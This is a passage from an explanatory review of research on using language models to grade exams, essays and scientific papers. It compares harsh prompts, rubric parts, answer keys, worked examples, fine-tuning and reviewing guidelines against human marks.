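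The damage therefore came mainly from the scoring policy, not the tone. The ban on partial credit contradicts the rubric, which gives points for the separate steps of a task. Applying the ban also requires knowing whether the code runs, which the models could not check.

A model that gives low marks after an order to be harsh is partly doing as it was told, and a human grader would also have become stricter. But Llama withheld points from everyone, even giving zero to students whose work the human graders thought excellent. Obedience can't explain this, because the order allowed the model to withhold points only for faulty work.

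### Three kinds of failure

Models with similar errors could fail in different ways. GLM-4-32B had an error of 9.66 and gave 273 students zero on the first question. Gemma-3-27B had a larger error, 11.55, but gave no one zero on that question.

The researchers sorted the models by what happened to students who got zero on the first question. Five models usually gave those students zero on the second question too, as if they had stopped grading. Another five gave most of those students some points on the second question, so the zeros affected some parts of the exam more than others. The remaining nine, including two Gemini models, gave few zeros on the first question and mostly lowered marks instead.

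In the group of models with selective zeros, the score and the explanation sometimes contradicted each other. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave one student 0 of 12 on a question where both human graders had given full marks. According to its explanation, the student had completed most of the tasks, and the steps it listed were worth 10 points. The researchers read the explanations from two models in this group. On the first question, 20% of one model's zeros and 43% of the other's came with an explanation that awarded points.

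When the researchers removed the breakdown of points from the prompt banning partial credit, errors generally grew across the five models tested. Llama-3.3-70B's rose from 13.52 to 19.94 and GLM-4-32B's from 9.66 to 15.58, although Gemma-3-27B's barely changed. Under the ordinary prompt, removing the breakdown made little difference. These results count against one possible explanation, that the ban conflicted with the rubric and the models followed the ban in the score and the rubric in the explanation. If that were the cause, removing the breakdown should have reduced the conflict and raised the marks.

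The breakdown may have partly protected these models, perhaps because a list of small awards makes it harder to give a total of zero. The researchers couldn't confirm this, and on the second exam, removing the breakdown clearly hurt only two of the five models. They left the main rubric table in the prompt throughout, so the experiment doesn't show what the order to be harsh would do without any rubric.

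### The second exam

The researchers repeated the experiment on an introductory machine-learning exam from another course at the same university. The exam was worth about 65 points, and 1,038 students took it. Two people graded each student's work, and their scores differed by 5.13 points on average. The harsh order made ten of the 17 open models worse and the other seven better. Llama-3.1-8B again gave every student zero.

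Under the ordinary prompt, 15 of the 17 models were too generous on this exam, some by around ten points. An order that lowers marks brings a generous grader's average closer to the correct one. The table gives the mean absolute error under the ordinary and harsh prompts for three of the models that improved, and for Gemini 3 Flash on about 100 students from each exam.

| Model | Computer vision | Machine learning | Signed error, machine learning |
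|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 4.50 → 14.91 | 11.12 → 5.58 | +10.44 → −1.55 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.14 → 9.82 | 10.64 → 5.42 | +10.31 → −1.67 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.20 → 8.77 | 10.36 → 6.79 | +9.13 → +0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.23 → 4.23 | 3.87 → 2.87 | +3.04 → +0.09 |

A more accurate average mark doesn't show better judgement. After the order to be harsh, Gemma's marks were almost exactly right on average but still off by 6.79 points for a typical student. None of the seven open models that improved got its error below the 5.13 points by which humans disagreed.

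An order to be harsh can lower marks a lot without changing who does well. On the machine-learning exam, it moved Gemini Flash-Lite's marks from 5.98 points too high to 7.83 points too low, but their rank correlation with the human scores was 0.88 both times.

A teacher who had tried the order to be harsh only on the machine-learning exam might have concluded that it improves grading, and then ruined the computer vision marks by using it there too. If a model is too generous by a known amount, it is safer to subtract that amount, as Sunkavalli did with the Brazilian essays. The teacher then knows the size of the correction, and it can't reduce every mark to zero.

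### Does a harsh prompt sharpen distinctions?

Overton's *LLM-as-a-Judge*, an article published by the University of Idaho, gives a more favourable account of harsh prompts. It describes a grader that was too lenient to be useful. Overton had four models classify 400 texts as positive, neutral or negative and explain their answers. One of the four, GPT-OSS-120B, also graded the explanations on nine criteria, including coherence and factuality. For coherence, the prompt described five levels, from no logical flow between sentences to excellent flow.

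Most ratings were close to the top of the five-point scale. In three added lines, Overton then told the grader to be "extremely harsh, but fair", reminded it to respond as a harsh critic, and asked it to review its answer for harshness before finishing. The ratings became lower and more varied. Average coherence fell from 4.89 to 4.50 for Command A's explanations and from 4.84 to 4.31 for Gemma 3's.

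Overton had identified a real problem, because a grader that gives nearly everything a 5 can't separate good work from mediocre work. Ratings need some spread, but a grader could also produce spread by lowering ratings at random. The test had no human ratings or answer key to show whether the explanations that lost points were worse, so it measured the spread of the ratings but not their accuracy.

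The statistical tests don't settle the question either, because they show only that the two sets of ratings differ, which severity alone could cause. One of them, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far ratings must move on average to turn one distribution into the other. The distances were between 0.147 and 0.248, and the average rating fell by almost exactly the same amounts. If many ratings had risen while others fell, the distances would have been larger than the drops, so nearly all the movement was downward. This would happen if the grader had only become more severe, but it might also happen if the grader had become better at finding faults, since ratings near 5 have little room to rise.

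Overton reports how well the models did on the original classification task, which allows a rough check of the grades. Command A did best, and Gemma 3 was included as a weak model for comparison. The harsh prompt widened Command A's lead over Gemma 3 in coherence from 0.05 to 0.19, as expected. But GPT-OSS, which also did well on the task, fell from 4.86 to 3.63 on coherence, and its average over all nine criteria went from slightly above Gemma 3's to slightly below it. This isn't strong evidence against the harsh prompt, since a model can classify texts well and explain itself badly. Overton suspected that the grader had graded its own work too harshly and wondered whether the result would hold in a larger sample.

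The ordinary prompt already asked for "very critical" evaluations, while warning the grader not to invent faults. The experiment therefore compared a critical prompt with a harsher one that added a round of review, and the review may itself have affected the results.

### When the grader only has to check an answer

Orders to be strict did much less harm in *SLMJury*, where Laddha and colleagues asked small models whether a student's final answer matched the official one. They gave five of the models different roles and collected 64,824 verdicts for each combination of model, role and response length. The strict role was a "highly critical academic reviewer" who should lower the score when uncertain, and the lenient role was a supportive teacher who gives partial credit.

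When limited to a one-word verdict, Qwen3-14B was right 89.51% of the time without a role, 89.38% in the strict role and 89.40% in the lenient one. Phi-4 was similarly stable. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell only from 86.79% to 86.67% in the strict role, even though the model gave every student zero under the harsh order in both university exams.

The difference between the tasks probably explains much of this. A maths answer either matches the official answer or doesn't, so a strict grader has little room to be harsher. The exam graders had a reference answer too, but they had to decide how many points an imperfect program deserved. Unlike the order to the exam graders, the strict role in *SLMJury* didn't forbid partial credit, which a yes-or-no verdict can't give anyway.

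An answer key didn't protect every model. In the lenient role, Llama's accuracy fell to 76.59% because it began to accept wrong answers that came with plausible reasoning. When Phi-4-mini could reason at length before its verdict, the strict role reduced its accuracy from 87.61% to 75.70%, and the model began to reject correct answers.

Laddha and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives the role more opportunity to influence the verdict, but their results only partly support this. With longer reasoning, the differences between roles grew in three of the five models but shrank in Qwen3-4B and Llama. In the computer-vision exam, reasoning reduced Gemini Flash-Lite's error under the harsh order from 5.75 to 3.73.

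### Repairing the grader

To make graders follow the rubric more closely and give fewer zeros, the exam researchers had four open models mark about 100 students' answers one rubric row at a time instead of a whole question at once, then added up the points. Under the harsh order, this reduced GLM-4-32B's error from 8.90 to 5.01. It barely helped Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (21.24 to 20.00) or Mistral (27.25 to 26.27), and Llama gave zero on every row. The models applied the ban on partial credit to each criterion just as they had applied it to the whole question.

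The researchers also had each model mark the work once under each prompt, then settle the differences under the ordinary prompt. This brought the errors back to roughly their level without the harsh order, but it took three times as many requests, so deleting the order would have been simpler.

Training worked much better. The researchers trained five small open models on about 3,900 answers from the two exams to predict the average of the two human marks. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. They then tested the models on work from 322 students whose answers were not used in training. The table shows the mean absolute error, averaged over the five models.

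| | Computer vision | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between the two human graders | 2.83 | 5.19 |
| Before training | 5.54 | 7.95 |
| After training on the other exam only | 3.57 | 5.36 |
| After training on both exams | 1.87 | 3.41 |

On the fairer test, the models trained on both exams did better than a human grader in nine of ten cases and about as well in the other. They also became better at telling students apart. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B's marks for computer vision had a standard deviation of only 2.1 points, compared with 8.0 for the human averages. Of its 114 marks, 43 were wrong by more than ten points. After training, each of the five models made at most one error that large.

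After training, the harsh order also had little effect. Before training, it raised Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's error on the computer-vision exam from 4.06 to 23.81. Afterwards, the error was 1.89 without the order and 1.85 with it. Across both exams and all five models, none of the three harsh wordings added more than 0.32 points to a trained model's error. A lenient prompt still raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's error on the machine-learning exam from 3.45 to 5.26.

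These results apply most directly to a course that reuses an exam and has hundreds of marked answers to it, because the trained models had seen other students' answers to the same questions. Training on only one exam usually helped with the other, but the average error remained above the level of human disagreement. A model that ignores an unreasonable order to be harsh may also ignore a reasonable one, so a teacher who changes the marking standard may have to retrain it.

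## Which part of a rubric does the work?

The graders of the two university exams received several kinds of guidance besides the reference solution, and preparing all of it takes a teacher far longer than copying out an official answer. Researchers test which parts are worth the effort by removing one at a time and having the same models grade the same work again.

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) removed parts of the rubric for questions from Taiwan's national exams. As long as the graders had the official answer, removing the criteria made no measurable difference. Without the official answer, they agreed less and gave higher marks. For essays and other work with no single right answer, the evidence is more mixed, and the criteria can matter more than a model answer.

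### Grading with the full rubric

Lin built a tool that turns published exams into tests for AI models. An expensive model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the exam papers once and extracts each question with its rubric, and cheaper models then do the grading. The rubric includes the official answer as well as any criteria and levels the examiners published.

The 24 questions covered eight subjects, including mathematics, chemistry, civics and Chinese. They called for short answers, essays or drawings, which the models described in words. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered them at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The same six configurations then graded every answer three times.

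No people marked the answers, so Lin checked the scale by adding an empty answer sheet and one with the official answers, which exist for 16 of the questions. Six graders marked the eight sheets over three rounds, producing 3,456 verdicts. They gave the empty sheet zero every time and the official answers 99% of the marks on average. A grader that had stopped grading, as Llama did under the harsh order, would have failed this check. But the check doesn't show whether a half-right answer gets half the marks.

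The answer being graded explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and the choice of grader explained 0.2%. In Sunkavalli's study of Brazilian essays, differences in graders' severity accounted for 17%. The 95.6% somewhat overstates how well graders can tell answers apart, because it includes differences between questions. If all the writers do well on one question and badly on another, graders can agree about that without being able to rank two answers to the same question.

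Stronger graders did no better. Raising Luna's reasoning effort from low to high raised the score of its own answers from 79.0% to 93.4%, but raising a grader's effort changed the marks it gave by at most 0.6 percentage points. Lin also had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 grade everything once. Their marks were about as close to the cheaper graders' consensus as the cheaper graders' own marks were.

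### Removing the criteria, then the answer

Lin tested the removals on the twelve questions with the most detailed rubrics. The six graders marked all eight sheets again, first without the criteria and levels, then without the official answer as well. Reliability in the table is the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement, so a value of 1 would mean that the marks don't depend on which model grades.

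| What the grader received with the question | Reliability | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and levels | 0.880 | – |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | +1.6% of full marks |
| Nothing | 0.628 | +7.4% of full marks |

Removing the official answer affected some questions more than others. The writers' answers had clearly differed in quality on five of the twelve questions. Without any guidance, the graders still spread their scores as widely as before on the mathematics question and one civics question. On questions whose answers could only be checked against the official answer, the spread shrank to about a third of what it had been.

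Without an answer key, a grader's ability starts to matter because it has to solve the mathematics problem itself. If it can't, it has nothing to compare the work with and gives similar marks to all plausible answers. Luna's marks without the key differed from the full-rubric consensus by 14.3% of full marks at low effort and 11.4% at high effort.

The evidence against the criteria comes from only nine of the twelve questions, the ones where the official answer could have replaced the criteria. The other three were writing tasks with no published official answer, so the first removal already left the grader with nothing to grade against.

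Lin needed the removals because comparing different questions can be misleading. Six of the 24 questions came without published criteria, and reliability on them was only 0.466, compared with at least 0.944 on the others. Yet the graders disagreed about each answer no more than they did on the questions with detailed rubrics. Reliability also depends on how far apart the answers' scores are:

reliability = variance between answers / (variance between answers + noise)

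On those six questions, the answers' scores had a standard deviation of only 0.043, where 1 is full marks. A reliability of 0.466 therefore implies noise of about 0.0021:

0.043² / (0.043² + 0.0021) ≈ 0.47

On the questions with one detailed criterion, the standard deviation was 0.221. The same amount of noise gives:

0.221² / (0.221² + 0.0021) ≈ 0.96

This is very close to the 0.953 that Lin measured. The low reliability therefore came from the similar scores, not from greater disagreement. The scores may have been similar because the criteria were missing or because most of the six questions were essays.

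### Length, model family and the limits of the experiment

Lin found no preference among graders for longer answers or for answers from their own model family, although other studies have found both. Sonnet's answers were more than twice as long as Luna's, yet their average scores differed by less than one percentage point. Luna's graders slightly preferred Sonnet's answers to Luna's, and Sonnet's graders scored the two families almost equally.

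Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with a typical rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74. Lin argues that answers that meet more of the criteria are both longer and better. This is plausible, but without human marks it is hard to rule out that Sonnet's answers were slightly worse and scored a little higher because of their length.

Most of the answers were strong, averaging about 87% of the marks, so the experiment is a weak test of whether graders can tell good answers from better ones. Whatever guidance the graders had, they scored the six writers' essays within four percentage points of each other. The essays may have been equally good, or the graders may have been unable to judge them. Lin also didn't vary the tone of the request, so the experiment doesn't show whether an official answer keeps graders from marking down sound work when the prompt is harsh.

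### The same removal on an exam marked by people

*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* describes a similar test with human marks for comparison. Gemini Flash-Lite graded the 35-point computer vision exam with the ordinary prompt, and the researchers removed one part of the prompt at a time.

| Part removed | Mean absolute error | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.34 | −1.78 |
| Reference solution | 4.13 | +3.30 |
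| Grading guidelines | 3.34 | −1.42 |
| Breakdown of points | 3.22 | −1.45 |

Without the reference solution, the grader went from giving students an average of 1.78 points too few to giving them 3.30 too many. Marks rose by about 5 points on a 35-point exam, but the mean absolute error grew by only 0.8 because marks that were too high largely replaced marks that were too low. The prompt still included the main rubric table, so criteria alone didn't prevent generous marking.

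Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model, depended less on the solution. On about 100 students, its error rose from 1.23 to 1.63 without the solution and to 1.60 without the guidelines. With so few students, chance may explain part of either increase.

### When an answer key misleads

An answer key can also make a grader too strict. In the same study, removing the reference solution reduced Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's error on the computer vision exam from 7.49 to about 4.37. The model's explanations showed that it had often penalised students for harmless differences from the solution, such as different variable names. On the machine-learning exam, removing the solution left this model's error almost unchanged. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) reports a similar exception for an older model, Gemini 1.5, whose error fell from 30.25% to 26.53% without the mark scheme.

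Incomplete keys cause false rejections too. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), graders checked 624 answers to factual questions against reference answers. They were too lenient 5 times and too strict 66 times, mostly because the references were incomplete. For 26 correct answers that the reference-based labels counted as wrong, graders with only the references gave average scores of about 0.3, while graders with facts retrieved from other sources gave 0.65 to 0.78. An answer that matches the key is therefore very likely to be right, but one that doesn't match needs a further check.

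Graders also tend to trust a wrong answer key. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, tested five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 1,151 answers to school and university physics questions. Official solutions reduced the models' errors and brought their ranking of the answers closer to the human one. False solutions made the marks less accurate but didn't make the ranking much worse. The models deferred to the solution they were given instead of checking the physics themselves.

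Proofs are hard to grade against a rubric because a valid proof may use a different method from the official one. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, inserted errors into solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had experts grade the 48 resulting solutions from 0 to 7. None of the 20 models they tested agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other, even in the version of the test that supplied an official solution and a marking scheme.

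### Work without a single right answer

On open-ended tasks, criteria can matter more than a reference answer. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) tested two graders on such tasks, including following instructions and using tools. Each task had handwritten criteria, descriptions of five score levels and a reference answer worth the top score. The table shows the correlation between the graders' scores and human scores.

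| What the grader received | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

In these tasks, the reference answer is only one of many good responses, while the criteria apply to all of them. Either the reference answer or the criteria alone prevented most of the loss, so the two seem to contain much of the same information.

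The results also suggest a weakness in Lin's evidence. When Yamauchi and colleagues removed the criteria, GPT-4o's repeated scores stayed as consistent as before, but their correlation with the human scores fell from 0.666 to 0.591. Lin measured agreement between models, so Lin could have missed a similar loss of accuracy.

Essays are even harder to mark. Yeadon and colleagues had their models mark 55 scripts, each containing five short physics essays. Without guidance, the models were harsher and less consistent than the human markers. Adding marking guidance didn't improve how the models ranked the scripts. Adding graded examples moved the average mark close to the human average, but the rank correlation stayed near zero.

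A grader can get the average and spread of the marks right and still rank the essays wrongly. Suppose five essays deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20, and a grader gives them 20, 18, 16, 14 and 12. The average and spread are exactly right, but the ranking is backwards. The low correlation may not be entirely the graders' fault, since people also disagree about essays.

### Rubrics and graded examples

Graded examples were more useful in a bioinformatics course at the University of Ljubljana. In *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models*, Poličar, Curk and colleagues (2025) compared six models with teaching assistants on 670 answers to 36 written questions. The full prompt contained the correct answer, a rubric with one to four criteria, and up to ten answers that the assistants had already graded.

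With the rubric but no examples, the models were stricter than the assistants and credited fewer criteria as met. With examples but no rubric, they were too lenient. With both, their severity was closest to the assistants'. The share of criteria they judged correctly hardly changed, so the rubric and examples mainly affected how strict the models were, not how well they told met criteria from unmet ones.

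The researchers warn that models can be "unpredictably pedantic" about a criterion's wording. Examples may counter this by showing how loosely the assistants applied the criterion. But examples alone worked well only for the simpler questions. The rubric was essential for hard and open-ended questions, because their answers varied too much for ten examples to cover.

Examples can also make a lenient grader stricter. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, the researchers gave Qwen3-Coder-30B two worked examples per question, scored by a Gemini model instead of people. The model's error fell from 4.50 to 3.34 on the computer vision exam, where it had been too strict, and from 11.12 to 5.84 on the machine-learning exam, where it had been far too generous. The examples seem to have shown the model what a typical mark was on each exam. But they didn't always do as much to correct a grader's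 tendency to mark too high or too low. On the computer vision exam, Flash-Lite's marks went from 1.78 points too low to 1.09 too high.

### How much detail helps

A short rubric can work about as well as a long one. Yoshida (2025), in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, had four models score 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. They used the original 375-word rubric, a 78-word summary or no rubric. The measure was quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the disagreement between two sets of scores with what chance would produce:

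weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between paired scores) / (average squared gap if the same scores were paired at random)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Three of the models did better with either rubric than with none, but the full rubric improved on the summary by less than 0.01 or not at all. The fourth, Gemini 1.5 Flash, got worse as the rubric became more detailed, because it gave higher and higher scores. All four models are now old, and their kappas of around 0.6 were well below the 0.8 to 0.9 that is typical between experts.

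The value of a detailed rubric also depends on how many scores the grader has to give. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) compared full rubric text with prompts that gave only the scale and, where there were several traits, the trait names. The table shows weighted kappa on three collections of essays for Llama 3.1 70B, the best of their five models.

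| Essay collection | Scores for each essay | Short prompt | Full rubric text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | One overall score | 0.533 | 0.601 |
| DREsS | Three traits | 0.414 | 0.394 |
| ELLIPSE | Six traits | 0.321 | 0.235 |

The full text helped all five models with the overall score and hurt all five on the three-trait essays. On the six-trait essays, two models got worse, two improved slightly and one stayed the same. Llama 3.1 70B also graded more severely with the full text. Its cohesion scores, on a five-point scale, went from 0.12 too low to 0.55 too low. Kucia and colleagues suggest that several long definitions compete for the model's attention, but they didn't test this explanation.

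Extra detail is more likely to help if it gives the grader information it couldn't work out alone. *Grade Like a Human* (2024) found that detailed rubrics improved grading on hard questions, which the models couldn't answer reliably themselves, but worsened it on an easier set. This fits Lin's finding about questions that graders could solve, but the rubrics for the easier set differed in source as well as detail. A model had generated the detailed rubric, while the simple one was the official answer.

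Detail added by a language model can make a rubric worse. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that write research reports, found that adding concrete examples to human-written criteria raised the graders' agreement with people by 3% to 4% on yes-or-no judgements. Having a language model expand the criteria lowered agreement by 15% to 20%, probably because the added text changed their meaning or emphasis.

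*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that more detailed instructions tended to make scores more consistent across different wordings of the prompt, another possible benefit of detail that measures of accuracy miss. A grader that is less sensitive to the prompt's wording may also be less sensitive to tone, but that requires a separate test.

### The number of levels

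More levels give a grader more chances to be wrong. When Deng and colleagues moved from two categories to five, their grader's accuracy fell from 76% to 57%. Random guesses would also be less accurate with more categories, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, fell too, from 0.51 to 0.34. The grader often labelled irrelevant answers "partially correct".

Leaving disputed answers to people also helped less with five categories. Requiring more agreement between repeated runs raised accuracy from 59.3% to 64.1%, but left the model grading only 54% of the answers. But the five categories also separate different kinds of wrong answer, such as contradictory and irrelevant ones, which a teacher may need to know about.

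For numerical scores, a moderate number of levels seems to work best. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that models usually agreed most closely with people on a scale from 0 to 5. Yamauchi and colleagues found that describing only the lowest and highest of their five levels worked as well as describing all of them. A teacher could therefore start by describing the two extremes, and describe the middle levels only if doing so brings the model's scores closer to the teacher's on a sample of marked work.

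### Choosing the parts for the work

For questions with a checkable answer, a teacher should first supply a verified official answer and any acceptable alternatives. If partly correct work earns points, the grader also needs criteria, because an official answer doesn't show how much each step is worth. For open-ended tasks, a few clear criteria should come first, with a model answer as an illustration. Graded examples can also help set the right severity. None of these parts reliably makes a grader better at ranking essays, so teachers should check essay scores against human rankings as well as human averages. Scientific papers have no answer key either, so their graders rely on criteria, sometimes in checklists that add points for each criterion met.

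## Do real reviewing criteria improve verdicts on scientific papers?

Academic conferences publish guidelines on what reviewers should look for in a paper, and some also publish the reviewers' scores. Researchers can give a model the same criteria and compare its scores with the reviewers'. Most of these tests use ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine-learning conference. So far, conference guidelines and instructions to be selective have often brought a model's average score closer to the human average, but they have barely improved its ability to tell better papers from worse ones.

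### From generous models to harsh ones

Language models have often over-rated weak papers. When Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate 500 papers that ICLR had rejected in 2023, it gave 479 of them at least a 5, a score that nearly all accepted papers had reached with human reviewers, even though the prompt asked it to be critical and included a sample paper for each score. Some of the rejected papers had probably reached a 5 with human reviewers too, so the figure exaggerates the model's leniency. But the model's rating was typically 2.48 points higher than the human average when that average was 3.5, and 0.34 points lower when it was 7.5. Chance explains part of this difference, because some papers with very low scores happened to get harsh reviewers.

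Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found that the scores from two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, barely distinguished weak papers from strong ones. Human reviewers gave clear rejections an average of 3.4, borderline papers 5.4 and clear acceptances 6.8. The models, reading only the text, gave all three groups between 7.0 and 7.2.

Not all stronger models are lenient. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, tested three of them on 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave rejected papers a median rating of 4, as human reviewers did, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them a 6. All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none rated papers chosen for talks clearly higher than those accepted as posters, although the human reviewers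 did. The comparison favors the human ratings because the conference used them to make its decisions.

The newest models can be too harsh. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027 before the conference announced its decisions. On the main sample of 24 papers, 31% of the human reviews favoured acceptance. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, favoured accepting 82% of the papers, while Opus 5.5, released in September, favoured accepting only 12%. GPT-6 Astra favoured rejecting 18 of 20 award-winning papers that it hadn't recognized. An instruction written to restrain a generous model could therefore make its successor's verdicts much worse.

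### Official guidelines

In *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review*, Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) had three open models rate 1,500 papers submitted to ICLR 2024 on a scale from 1 to 10. The models used either no guidelines or those of ICLR, NeurIPS (another large machine-learning conference) or ARR (a reviewing service for language-technology research). Each set came in two versions, the published text and a list of instructions that ChatGPT made from it.

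The researchers measured the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the model's score and the average human score. It gives large misses more weight than the mean absolute error does.

| Guidelines | Qwen3-30B | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.06 | 3.86 | 3.58 |
| ICLR, published text | 2.91 | 2.91 | 2.89 |
| NeurIPS, published text | 2.07 | 2.72 | 2.51 |
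| ARR, published text | 3.18 | 3.27 | 3.32 |
| ICLR, rewritten | 2.99 | 3.05 | 3.09 |
| NeurIPS, rewritten | 3.08 | 3.18 | 3.32 |
| ARR, rewritten | 2.97 | 3.06 | 3.16 |

Guidelines reduced the error in 16 of the 18 comparisons, though Li and colleagues conclude that they reduced it for every model. Both exceptions are for Qwen3-30B, whose error rose slightly with the published ARR text and with the rewritten NeurIPS text.

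Even the best result is poor compared with a guess. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) gives the figures needed to work out how well someone would do by giving every paper the average score. At ICLR 2024, ratings of the same paper had a variance of 2.18, and the variance between papers was 0.57. With about 3.9 reviews for each paper, the error of always guessing the average would be:

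√(0.57 + 2.18/3.9) ≈ 1.1

Qwen3-30B with the NeurIPS guidelines, the best combination in the table, had an error of 2.07, almost twice as large.

The same figures suggest that most of the error without guidelines came from leniency. Li and colleagues report that Qwen3-30B gave a large share of the papers the same score, which they describe as the dataset average. That score can't have been close to the human average of about 4.9, or the error would have been near 1.1. A model that gave every paper an 8 would have an error of about 3.3, close to the error they found.

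The guidelines may therefore have helped mainly by lowering the scores. Li and colleagues say that the NeurIPS text also brought the scores closer to human judgements, but they report no rank correlations. Their comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the guidelines, because the prompts that included them explained the scale too, with 8 meaning "accept" and 5 "borderline", while the prompt without them asked only for a rating of the paper's quality. A paper can deserve an 8 for general quality and still not be good enough for a selective conference.

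The explained scale was the same for all the guidelines, so it can't account for the success of the published NeurIPS text. The numbered checklist in that text may have helped. In one review using it, Qwen3-30B criticized an ICLR paper for failing to meet checklist items such as reporting error bars and discussing possible harm to society. It gave the paper a 6, compared with an 8 under a different set of guidelines. Most of the improvement disappeared with the rewritten NeurIPS instructions, which leave out the checklist. Li and colleagues didn't test whether the checklist caused the lower scores, but if it did, the model came closer to the human average partly by applying another conference's rules.

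### Criteria inferred from past reviews

Written guidelines may differ from what reviewers care about, so Li and colleagues also tried to extract criteria from past reviews. They sorted ICLR 2024 reviews into good, middling and bad by length, timing, use of references and consistency. They gave 30 reviews from each group to Gemini 2.5 Pro and had it write a checklist of ten questions about strengths and ten about faults. The questions include whether the paper tackles a timely problem and whether its contribution is incremental.

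The models used each checklist in two ways. In one version they read it and then chose a rating freely. In the other they answered every question, added a point for each strength and subtracted a point for each fault. They converted the total, s, into a rating:

rating = 9 × (s + 10)/20 + 1, rounded to a whole number

| Source of the checklist | How the model set the rating | Qwen3-30B | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
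|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good reviews | Freely | 3.22 | 3.13 | 3.48 |
| Good reviews | By adding points | 4.42 | 4.26 | 4.57 |
| Bad reviews | Freely | 3.14 | 3.06 | 3.69 |
| Bad reviews | By adding points | 4.28 | 4.26 | 4.62 |

When the models rated freely, the inferred criteria clearly helped only DeepSeek. The quality of the source reviews made little difference, perhaps because all the checklists cover much the same things: novelty, clear writing, strong experiments and fair comparisons with earlier methods. Official guidelines usually did better than the inferred criteria, but DeepSeek's error was lower with either inferred checklist than with the published ARR text.

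Adding points made the error larger in every case. The formula probably explains much of this. A paper with eight of the ten strengths and one of the ten faults has a total of 7, which gives a rating of 9. To receive the average human score of about 4.9, a paper would need a total of about −1.4, which means more faults than strengths. Most submissions address a current problem, report experiments and are reasonably clear, so the formula is likely to rate them highly. A model that gave every paper a 9 would have an error of about 4.3, close to the errors in the table.

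The formula also gives every question the same weight. A paper loses 0.45 points before rounding if its results don't support its main claim, and it gains the same amount if it is clearly written. A human reviewer would often treat the unsupported claim as decisive.

These results count against this way of turning answers into a score. They don't show that a model judges papers badly when it checks criteria one at a time, because the answers might still rank the papers well. Li and colleagues also didn't try adding points with the official guidelines, so it isn't clear whether better criteria would have helped.

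### Instructions to be conservative

A larger experiment provides rank correlations. In *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026) used ten prompts to have DeepSeek-V3.2 rate 7,083 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. All ten prompts included a review form with scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, and an overall rating from 1 to 10. The table compares the overall ratings with the average human ratings. The average gap is the mean signed error, so a positive number means the model's ratings were too high on average.

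| Prompt | Average gap | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review form only | 1.460 | 1.577 | 0.377 |
| Plus reviewer guidelines | 1.397 | 1.526 | 0.392 |
| Plus rules on conduct and ethics | 1.399 | 1.528 | 0.399 |
| Plus an area chair's selectivity | 0.199 | 0.942 | 0.387 |
| Typical scores and marking down | 0.052 | 0.961 | 0.321 |
| Standard tone | 1.330 | 1.464 | 0.423 |
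| Constructive tone | 1.295 | 1.449 | 0.389 |
| Critical tone | 0.748 | 1.115 | 0.403 |
| Domain expert | 1.362 | 1.495 | 0.415 |
| Quick review | 1.359 | 1.490 | 0.407 |

The first two rows are the closest to a direct test of reviewing criteria. The guidelines were to check proofs, experiments and comparisons with strong earlier methods, and not to reward an interesting idea without solid support. They improved the ranking slightly but left the scores almost as generous as before.

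The next prompt to make a large difference cast the model as an area chair, a senior reviewer who oversees other reviewers and recommends decisions. A rating of 6 or more required clear novelty, sound methods and strong evaluation, and the model had to choose the lower score when undecided between two. The average gap fell from about 1.4 points to 0.2, but the ranking didn't improve.

Compared with the review form alone, the area-chair prompt lowered the average rating by 1.26 points but barely changed the standard deviation of the model's errors (1.157 to 1.153). Subtracting 1.26 points from every score would have had nearly the same effect on the size of the errors. The root mean squared error with this prompt works out at 1.17, roughly the same as giving every paper the average score.

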